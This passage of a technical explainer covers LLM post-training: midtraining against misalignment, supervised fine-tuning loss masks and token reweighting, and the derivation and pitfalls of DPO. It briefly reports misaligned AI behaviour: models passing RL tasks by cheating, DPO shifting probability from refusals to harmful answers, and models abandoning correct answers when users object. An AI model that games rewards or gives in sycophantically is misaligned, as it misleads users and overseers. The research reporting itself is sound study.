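Even then, midtraining could reduce misalignment. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Li and colleagues' good examples with bad ones, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, but reached 65% without it. The documents probably kept more of their effect here because the remaining 98% of the examples supported them, whereas the dispatcher's remaining examples supported neither rule. With 20% bad examples, the midtrained model returned to the original rate of 67%. Li and colleagues had reported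 a much flatter rise, but their curve started at about 50% misalignment, which left little room for an increase. That starting point was far above the 5% they reported elsewhere for the same training.

Real post-training can contain unintended contrary examples, such as RL tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to protect against these, and say developers also have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

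## What changes when only the response counts towards the loss?

After midtraining, a model continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on example conversations, usually counting only the assistant's responses towards the loss. Counting only the responses is a very small code change, and experiments have given conflicting results on how much it helps.

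### From the data file to the update

An SFT dataset is a file of conversations. Each conversation is a list of messages, each with a role and some text. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant and tool. A network takes only a sequence of tokens as input, so a program called a chat template joins the messages into one text. It puts one marker before each message to show whose turn it is and another after it to show that the turn has ended. The markers are usually special tokens that ordinary text does not contain. During SFT the model learns to produce an answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so developers need to keep the same template when people later use the model.

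The training program also builds a loss mask, a second list as long as the token sequence. It holds the token weights from the general formula, here either 0 or 1. A typical mask for a conversation in which the assistant looks something up is as follows:

| Part of the sequence | Who supplies it in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Developer | 0 |
| User's message | User | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Template | 0 |
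| Request to a tool | Model | 1 |
| Result from the tool | Another program | 0 |
| Answer | Model | 1 |
| Marker that ends the assistant's turn | Model | 1 |

The loss covers only the tokens the model will later have to generate. These include the marker at the end of its turn, because a model that never learned to produce it would not stop at the right point.

A tool is a program, such as a search engine, that the model can call by writing a request. Other software runs the program and pastes the result into the sequence. If the result counted towards the loss, the model would learn to write plausible results itself instead of stopping for the real ones. Many results, such as the current temperature in Oslo, also can't be predicted from the conversation, so their tokens would get low probabilities and produce large gradients. The model could reduce the loss on those tokens only by memorising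 them.

The same method works for conversations with several turns. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so one forward pass predicts every assistant message from only the text before it. Setting the mask to 1 on all the assistant messages trains the model on them together. Some developers count only the last assistant message in the loss, for example because the earlier ones are of poor quality. The earlier messages still serve as context.

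From here on, the step is the same as in pre-training.

### A masked prompt still shapes the update

The network still reads a prompt that is masked from the loss, and attention carries information from the prompt into every response position. Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse, so the error on a response token also reaches the prompt's positions and adjusts the weights that processed them.

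For a table of weights $W$ inside a layer, the gradient is a sum over all positions in the sequence:

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_s \delta_s h_s^{\top}$$

Here $h_s$ is the list of numbers that enters the table at position $s$, and $\delta_s$ is the error signal that arrives there. Without a mask, the signal at a prompt position combines errors on later prompt tokens with errors on response tokens. With the mask, only the errors on response tokens remain.

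Suppose a prompt ends with "answer in French" and the example response is in French. The errors on the French words propagate back to the positions of "in French" and change how the network represents that phrase, so later positions can use it better. If a developer deleted the prompt instead of masking it, the model would only learn to write French more often.

Training only on responses also changes the model's predictions about prompts. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, compared the probabilities that three models gave to prompts and responses before and after SFT. When only the responses counted towards the loss, the probability of the prompts fell, while the probability of the responses hardly changed for two of the models. A model uses the same weights to predict both, so updates made for the responses also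 affect its predictions about the prompts, even though the loss excludes them. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this weakens a model's grasp of instructions, but it might be harmless, since an assistant never has to write the user's messages.

### How averaging divides the weight

If a prompt has 80 tokens and its response has 20, a loss that gives every token a weight of 1 averages 100 terms, 80 of them from the prompt. Masking the prompt tokens leaves only the 20 response terms, so each response token's share of the average rises from 1% to 5%.

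The prompt's share of the gradient can exceed 80%, because prompts are harder for base models to predict than responses, as Chatterjee and colleagues also found. If the model assigns an average probability of 0.4 to prompt tokens and 0.6 to response tokens, the errors add up to 48 for the prompt (80 × 0.6) and 8 for the response (20 × 0.4), so the prompt accounts for 86% of the total.

Masking the prompt doesn't determine how to average the loss over responses of different lengths. Suppose a batch has one response of 10 tokens and one of 190. Averaging over all 200 tokens gives the short response 5% of the weight. Averaging within each response first, and then over the two responses, gives the short one 50%, so each of its tokens counts 19 times as much as a token in the long one. The choice could matter for alignment, since a refusal may take one sentence and an essay several pages.

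The choice can also change by accident. A batch that does not fit in memory has to go through the network in pieces. If the program averages by token within each piece and then averages the pieces, and the two responses fall into different pieces, the short one gets 50% of the weight even though the developer meant to average by token.

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, summed the loss over all tokens instead of averaging it, which worked better for them. Within a batch, all response tokens get equal weight, as they do when averaging by token. Across batches, those with more response tokens produce larger gradients, so a token counts as much in a batch of long responses as in a batch of short ones.

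### Does masking the prompt help?

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers set the weight on prompt tokens, with a default of 0.01. According to its documentation, a small weight could make training more stable when responses were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no study that had tested this claim, so they ran one.

"Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?" trained two Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three versions of Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. It tested ten prompt weights, from 0, where only the response counts towards the loss, to 1, where prompt tokens count as much as response tokens. In two versions of the data, the responses were several times longer than the prompts, and the prompt weight made no clear difference. The third version reversed long examples, so that the model had to predict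 the question from the answer. Its responses were on average about a twelfth as long as its prompts, and here the prompt weight did affect the scores. A curve fitted to the scores across all the benchmarks peaked at a prompt weight of about 0.24. On two benchmarks that call for long answers, the best weight was close to 1 and added about 20 percentage points, while the gains on multiple-choice and short-answer tests were below 2 points.

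Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small prompt weights made the loss fluctuate more, which contradicts OpenAI's explanation. They instead found that small weights kept the model closer to its starting point and large ones reduced how much it memorised. They ran each setting only once.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave every prompt token except the role markers a weight of 1. They trained Llama 2 7B on seven small datasets. With each dataset, the average score over 18 standard tasks was 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than with the prompt masked. But the base model scored 49.3, better than all seven masked models and six of the seven unmasked ones, so on these tasks counting the prompt mostly limited the damage done by fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% with one dataset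 of long prompts and short responses, but did not improve with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

Both studies point to overfitting. A few short responses give the model little to learn from except their exact wording, and the prompts add more varied text. The effect may be similar when the prompts are in a language that the model knows poorly. Ogundepo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 mathematics problems in nine African languages and tested it in five of them. It solved about 32% of the test problems when the prompt counted towards the loss and 30% when it did not. With 250 questions per language, this gap could easily be chance, and in English and French the model did better when only the response counted.

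### A test of 35 combinations

Chatterjee and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They gave prompt tokens a loss weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a loss weight $\lambda_r$, and varied each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gives 35 combinations excluding the one where both are zero. They trained each of five base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of three datasets with every combination, producing 525 models. They tested these on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and conversation. The standard mask ($\lambda_p = 0$, $\lambda_r = 1$) did not have the best average score for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The best combination for each pair beat it by 6.55% on average, relative to the standard mask's score.

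The average contains a small arithmetic error. The score of Gemma-2-2B trained on the AlpacaCleaned dataset rose from 48.85 to 50.87, which is a gain of 4.14%, but the published table lists it as 1.04%. Correcting this makes the average 6.76%. Six of the 15 gains are above 10%, and they pull the average above the median of 2.6%.

A more serious concern is that Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of 35 combinations on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain. Scores vary somewhat from run to run, so the highest of 35 would beat the standard mask even if all the combinations were equally good. In that case, the standard mask would also have a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 comparisons, since $(34/35)^{15} \approx 0.65$.

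Some of the combinations are also nearly equivalent. A prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 0.2 give the standard loss multiplied by 0.2, and AdamW largely cancels a constant factor. The 35 combinations have only 21 distinct ratios of prompt weight to response weight. For Mistral-7B on the Tülu-v2 dataset, the best combination had a prompt weight of zero, so its 1.6% gain came from the standard loss multiplied by a constant.

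The researchers got a better estimate of the gain by running preference training on all 525 models and testing them again. The gain was 8.01% when they reselected the best weights after this training, but 2.44% when they kept the weights that had won before it. They used the same benchmarks both times, so even the smaller figure may be somewhat too high.

Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at each benchmark separately, which gives 75 cases. A prompt weight above zero won in 43 of them, which they take as strong evidence against ignoring the prompt. But 30 of the 35 combinations have a prompt weight above zero, so those 30 would win about 64 cases by chance. The five with a prompt weight of zero won the other 32 cases, about three times their share, so this count favours masking.

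Their results on response length conflict with the two earlier studies. The best prompt weight tended to be higher for datasets with relatively long responses, where Huerta-Enochian and Ko had found no clear effect. But this trend is based on three datasets, which are too few to resolve the conflict.

Models trained only on the prompts in Tülu-v2, with a response weight of zero, improved over their base models on four of the five benchmarks, so prompts do contain something useful to learn. Masking them still seems a reasonable default when a dataset has plenty of long responses. Giving prompts some weight in the loss is most worth trying when responses are short or few.

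### Weighting response tokens unequally

The standard mask gives every response token a weight of 1, but unlikely tokens produce the largest errors and so have the most influence. Some of these tokens contain what the model has yet to learn, while others are arbitrary choices, such as starting a solution with "Let" when the model gave "We" a higher probability. Since 2025, several groups have therefore set each token's weight from the model's predictions, recomputing the weights at every step as in preference training and RL.

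In dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), the weight $w$ is $p$, the probability that the model gives the correct token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive this weight by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. The SFT gradient contains a factor of $1/p$ when it is rewritten as an average over text sampled from the model, and multiplying by $p$ removes that factor. In the earlier example, DFT reduces the error on "grey" from 0.755 to 0.185, and the same full-size update raises that word's probability to 0.31 instead of 0.55.

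Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, object that DFT also suppresses the tokens that teach something new. They worked out which weights bring a model closest to the expert behind the examples while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Ideally, an update would raise each token to the probability that the expert gives it. That probability is unknown, so they replace it with 0.93, which is close to the average confidence of models in their own correct answers:

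$$w = p \cdot \max\left(0,\; \ln\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The maximum sets the weight to zero for tokens above 0.93. Without it, common words such as "of", which the model already predicts almost perfectly, would get negative weights and become less likely.

TrimSFT, from Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, uses the gap $\Delta$ between the logit of the correct token and the highest logit among the others:

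$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta - 1.5)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right)$$

The weight is highest when the correct token leads by 1.5 and falls as this gap grows or shrinks. The researchers prefer the gap to probability because probabilities bunch together near 1, while the gap still separates tokens the model predicts fairly confidently from those it has learned thoroughly.

The next table gives the weights for a token with only one serious competitor.

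| Probability of the correct token | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT | TrimSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the proportions within each column matter. All three methods give little weight to very unlikely tokens, and InfoSFT and TrimSFT also drop those that the model already predicts well.

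### Large gains in mathematics

Reweighting makes a large difference on mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. Jia and colleagues used 20,000 solutions and got 15.5% with SFT, 29.3% with DFT and 31.8% with TrimSFT. TrimSFT had the best average on five of their six models, usually by a small margin over DFT.

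Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens seems to help most. Jia and colleagues tried a version of TrimSFT that trims only the easy tokens and keeps full weight on the unlikely ones, and it did worse than ordinary SFT. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) masked every token with a probability below 0.2. With this mask, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.0%, compared with 17.0% for ordinary SFT and 32.8% for a loss with the same gradient as DFT.

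Part of DFT's advantage comes from how researchers sample the answers. Wu and colleagues drew each token at random from the model's unaltered probabilities and averaged 16 attempts. A long solution offers many chances to draw a wrong token, so a model that is more certain scores higher even if its most likely answer is no better. DFT makes models very certain. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the randomness of its outputs fell almost to zero. They also tested models by always taking the most likely token, with these results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

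| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 27.8% |

Without the randomness, DFT beat SFT on only one of the three models. DFT also solved fewer problems than SFT on all three when each model had eight sampled attempts per problem and one correct answer was enough. With Llama-3.1-8B, DFT solved 29.6% of problems and SFT solved 57.4%. This matters if RL comes next, because RL needs some correct answers to reinforce. InfoSFT did best on both measures, so its gains do not come only from making the model more certain.

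### Where reweighting fails

A token can have a low probability because it is arbitrary or because the model has not yet learned something it should. Weights based on probability are the same in both cases, so they work badly when the training data is mostly new to the model.

Li, Qiu and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary SFT with a loss equivalent to DFT in three subjects. Before fine-tuning, the models gave tokens in the mathematics solutions an average probability of around 0.8, and the DFT-like loss produced better results. In medicine the average was about 0.5, and the two losses performed about equally well. The third subject was puzzles in which the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of text characters. The average there was about 0.01, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after ordinary SFT and none after training with the DFT-like loss. On general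 instructions, the DFT-like loss did better as the model grew from 3 to 14 billion weights, which fits the same pattern if larger models already give the training responses higher probabilities.

Other studies found similar failures:

- **New facts.** On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%, as Wu and colleagues report.
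- **A new format.** Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning texts that begin with an unfamiliar marker. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, the model started at 43.7% and reached 52.4% with SFT, 47.5% with InfoSFT and 38.1% with DFT.
- **Code.** In September 2026, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, compared SFT with DFT and three other reweighting methods. On Qwen3-4B-Base all four did worse than SFT, which averaged 45.7% against 40.0% for DFT. On the smallest of their three models all four did better.

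Jia and colleagues tested TrimSFT only on mathematics. In the earlier example, its formula gives "grey" a weight of 0.008, so TrimSFT would probably work poorly on unfamiliar material too.

One remedy is to use ordinary SFT first. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model for one epoch with SFT, which made the new format familiar, and then for a second with InfoSFT. On AIME, a harder competition, this model solved 50.0% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 43.3% after two epochs of SFT. That is a difference of two problems out of 30, and on AMC two epochs of SFT remained better.

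Another option is to tell the model what to predict instead. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 has the same effect as training towards a softer target. The correct token gets a share $w$ of the target, and the model's current predictions get the rest. For "grey" under DFT, this target is 0.50 for "blue", 0.43 for "grey" and 0.07 for "green". The part copied from the model's predictions produces no gradient, so a low weight shrinks the update without providing a better target. Xie and colleagues fill that part with predictions from a teacher model.

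Li, He and colleagues point out that none of the reweighting methods they compared uses negative weights, so these methods can change how strongly the model is trained towards an example but cannot train it away from one. Their own method first runs ordinary SFT and freezes the resulting change to the model. It then learns how strongly to apply that change at each token, with a multiplier that can be negative or greater than one. They report that their method had the best average mathematics and code scores on all three models, but they chose the best of 42 ranges for the multiplier using the test benchmarks themselves. The method also trains the model to be more certain, so its mathematics scores, which are averaged over 16 attempts, may benefit from reduced randomness, as DFT's did.

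Ordinary SFT data gives no direct reason for a negative weight, because every response in it is an example to follow.

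## How can preference pairs train a model in the same loop?

SFT cannot express that one response is worse than another. Suppose a user asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and a developer has two answers, one that just says "yes" and one that explains how to identify the species. SFT can train the model on the second answer, but then the model learns nothing from the bad one.

Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a better response (the "chosen" one) and a worse response (the "rejected" one), and preference training uses both responses. People or another language model can make the comparisons. Comparing two responses is often easier than writing a good one.

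### From comparisons to a score

A comparison gives only a winner, while training needs a number to improve. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often one response beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

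This is softmax with two options, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is 1 higher than the other's, and 88% if it is 2 higher. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these percentages. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit their choices.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build one from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number for the whole response. They train it with the loss

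$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the network scores them at 1.2 and 0.7, it gives the actual winner a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. As in pre-training, the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, but the answer is now the winner of a comparison instead of the next token.

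In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses and the reward model scores them. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model writes, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise it. The penalty keeps the model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

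### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model or RL. Its derivation starts from the RLHF objective.

Both terms of that objective are averages over the model's responses, so they combine into one: the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimising

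$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. This ideal model is the reference model with each probability scaled up or down according to reward. When $\beta$ is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

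Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

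$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

In this formula, $\Delta_w$ is the model's log-probability for the chosen response minus the reference model's, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response.

The language model also serves as its own reward model. A response's reward is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since training began. The training program computes each log-probability from an ordinary forward pass by adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens and leaving out the prompt's, as in SFT.

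### Positive and negative weights

Let $m$ be the margin, the whole expression inside $\sigma$. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

In the general formula, every token in the chosen response has a weight of $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and every token in the rejected response has the same weight with a minus sign. When $\beta$ is 0.1, these weights start at 0.05 and −0.05. They shrink to about 0.005 and −0.005 once the margin reaches 3. If the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −3, they grow to about 0.095 and −0.095.

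This shrinking limits the negative weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without it could make the model's output degenerate. But the weights never quite reach zero, so DPO still makes small updates on pairs the model has already learned.

The two signs also cancel over any opening the responses share. If both begin with "The capital of Australia is", those tokens have the same context in each response, so their gradients add up to zero. The direct training signal starts at the first word that differs.

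AdamW largely cancels the $\beta$ in front of the gradient, as it does any constant factor, so $\beta$ matters mostly through the margin. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the log-probability gap between the two responses has to widen by 30 before the margin reaches 3. At 5, the value that *WildTrace* (2026) used for Olmo 3 7B, the gap only has to widen by 0.6. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. But $\beta$ values from different papers are not always comparable, because some versions of DPO divide each log-probability by the length of the response. For responses of 50 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 with this division gives the same margin as 0.1 without it.

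### Two ways to reach the same loss

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The table shows two possible results of training with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

| | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Chosen response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | Unchanged |
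| Result A | +1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 2.7 times as high |
| Result B | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.37 times as high |

A developer would expect result A. In result B, the better response has lost almost two thirds of its probability, but the loss is the same as in result A because it depends only on the gap. The derivation does not rule this out. It identifies the best possible model, but a limited set of pairs provides little information about responses outside the set, and some of those must have become more likely in result B.

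Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for this effect, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. Earlier work had attributed it to complications such as long responses or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained three models on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with.

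| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

These are the largest falls in probability during training, averaged over ten prompts. The fall in the first row is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with a different or even opposite meaning.

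### Why the better response can lose probability

If training could change logits directly, displacement would not happen in these experiments. In the earlier "The sky is" example, with "grey" as the chosen token and "blue" as the rejected one, the DPO gradient would raise the logit of "grey", lower that of "blue" by the same amount and leave that of "green" unchanged, so the probability of "grey" would always rise.

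But training changes the network's weights, and all the tokens share one hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and the output layer multiplies it by −1 to get the logit for "No", by −2 for "Never" and by 1 for "Yes". The update has to raise the hidden state to favour "No" over "Never". Raising it by 1 lowers the logit for "No" by 1 and the logit for "Never" by 2, so the gap widens as intended. It also raises the logit for "Yes" by 1, which makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

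Razin and colleagues show that real models can behave the same way. The update moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output layer. If the tokens have similar meanings, most of what their rows share cancels out, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with a score called CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

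$$\text{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The higher a pair's score, the more probability the chosen response tends to lose. In two public preference datasets, this score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, whereas measures based on shared words did not.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the fall also occurs on prompts outside the training data, and likewise points to similar pairs as an important cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a different explanation, showing that a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response wins more comparisons than the model's implied rewards predict. A good response can therefore lose probability if its implied reward is already too high.

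Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the chosen refusals to harmful answers.

One remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which gives the chosen response extra positive weight that does not depend on the rejected one. Another is to remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores before training. Razin and colleagues found that both helped, but filtering prevented the loss of refusals more effectively.

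### What the contrast adds to imitation

DPO trains on chosen responses, so some of its benefit might come from imitating them. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the SFT model. With DPO, the model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, even if it could already write something better than both.

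The researchers first tested this on formatting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They fine-tuned it on responses with two or three headings and counted the headings again.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

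SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction that separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. DPO went far past the examples, until the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs don't specify how far to move in that direction, so the developer has to limit how far training goes.

The same approach also worked for general ability. The next table compares SFT on the chosen responses with DPO on the full pairs, and adds a later result from Olmo 3. The scores are benchmark averages, and Olmo 3 used different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

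| Model | Source of chosen responses | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model itself | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, development version | Qwen3 32B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT lowered the score in every row and DPO raised it. The gains for the Llama models are small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from the drop under SFT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with its own answers as the chosen ones and answers from a 3-billion-weight model in the same family as the rejected ones. Swapping these labels reduced the score to 63.2.

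Geng and colleagues got larger gains from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The original Tülu 3 recipe used responses from models with up to 72 billion weights, and grading them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as the chosen responses and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected ones, with no grading. This raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training.

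The paper explains this with a simplified model, for which it also gives a proof. Each teacher has some useful knowledge and some errors. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one leaves a direction that points, on average, towards the right answers. The teachers' errors remain, but in very many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own errors, so for a while the useful part has the larger effect. With too much training, the student starts to learn the errors as well.

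### How large should the difference be?

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap in average quality widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Only two datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the largest model, with 72 billion weights, and the rejected ones came from a model with 32 or 14 billion. The chosen and rejected responses both lost probability during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that displacement does more harm when both responses are much better than the model can write, because DPO then pushes down good behaviour.

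Ettinger and colleagues ran into a similar problem with Olmo 3. They started from an older recipe in which GPT models judge responses from a pool of other models. They updated it with a better judge and stronger models in the pool, but the new data did no better than the old. They concluded that the pool had become too good, leaving little contrast within the pairs. They then included weak models in the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. On a development version of the Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, the average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4. Simply pairing responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of data gave 60.4.

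For the reasoning model, they used only the Qwen3 pairs, in the experiment shown in the last row of the table above. The result doesn't quite fit Geng and colleagues' finding that SFT helps when the responses come from a model stronger than the student. Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above Olmo's 70.3, yet SFT on Qwen3's answers lowered all ten of Olmo's scores. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Olmo had already trained on better reasoning examples in its first round of SFT. DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

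### Differences nobody meant to teach

Large and small models differ in more than the quality of their answers. Larger models also write longer answers, for example, and DPO teaches the model being trained to do the same. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the length difference in the chat pairs to 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores, but they preferred the shorter answers.

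In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then replied with objections such as "Are you sure?". Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

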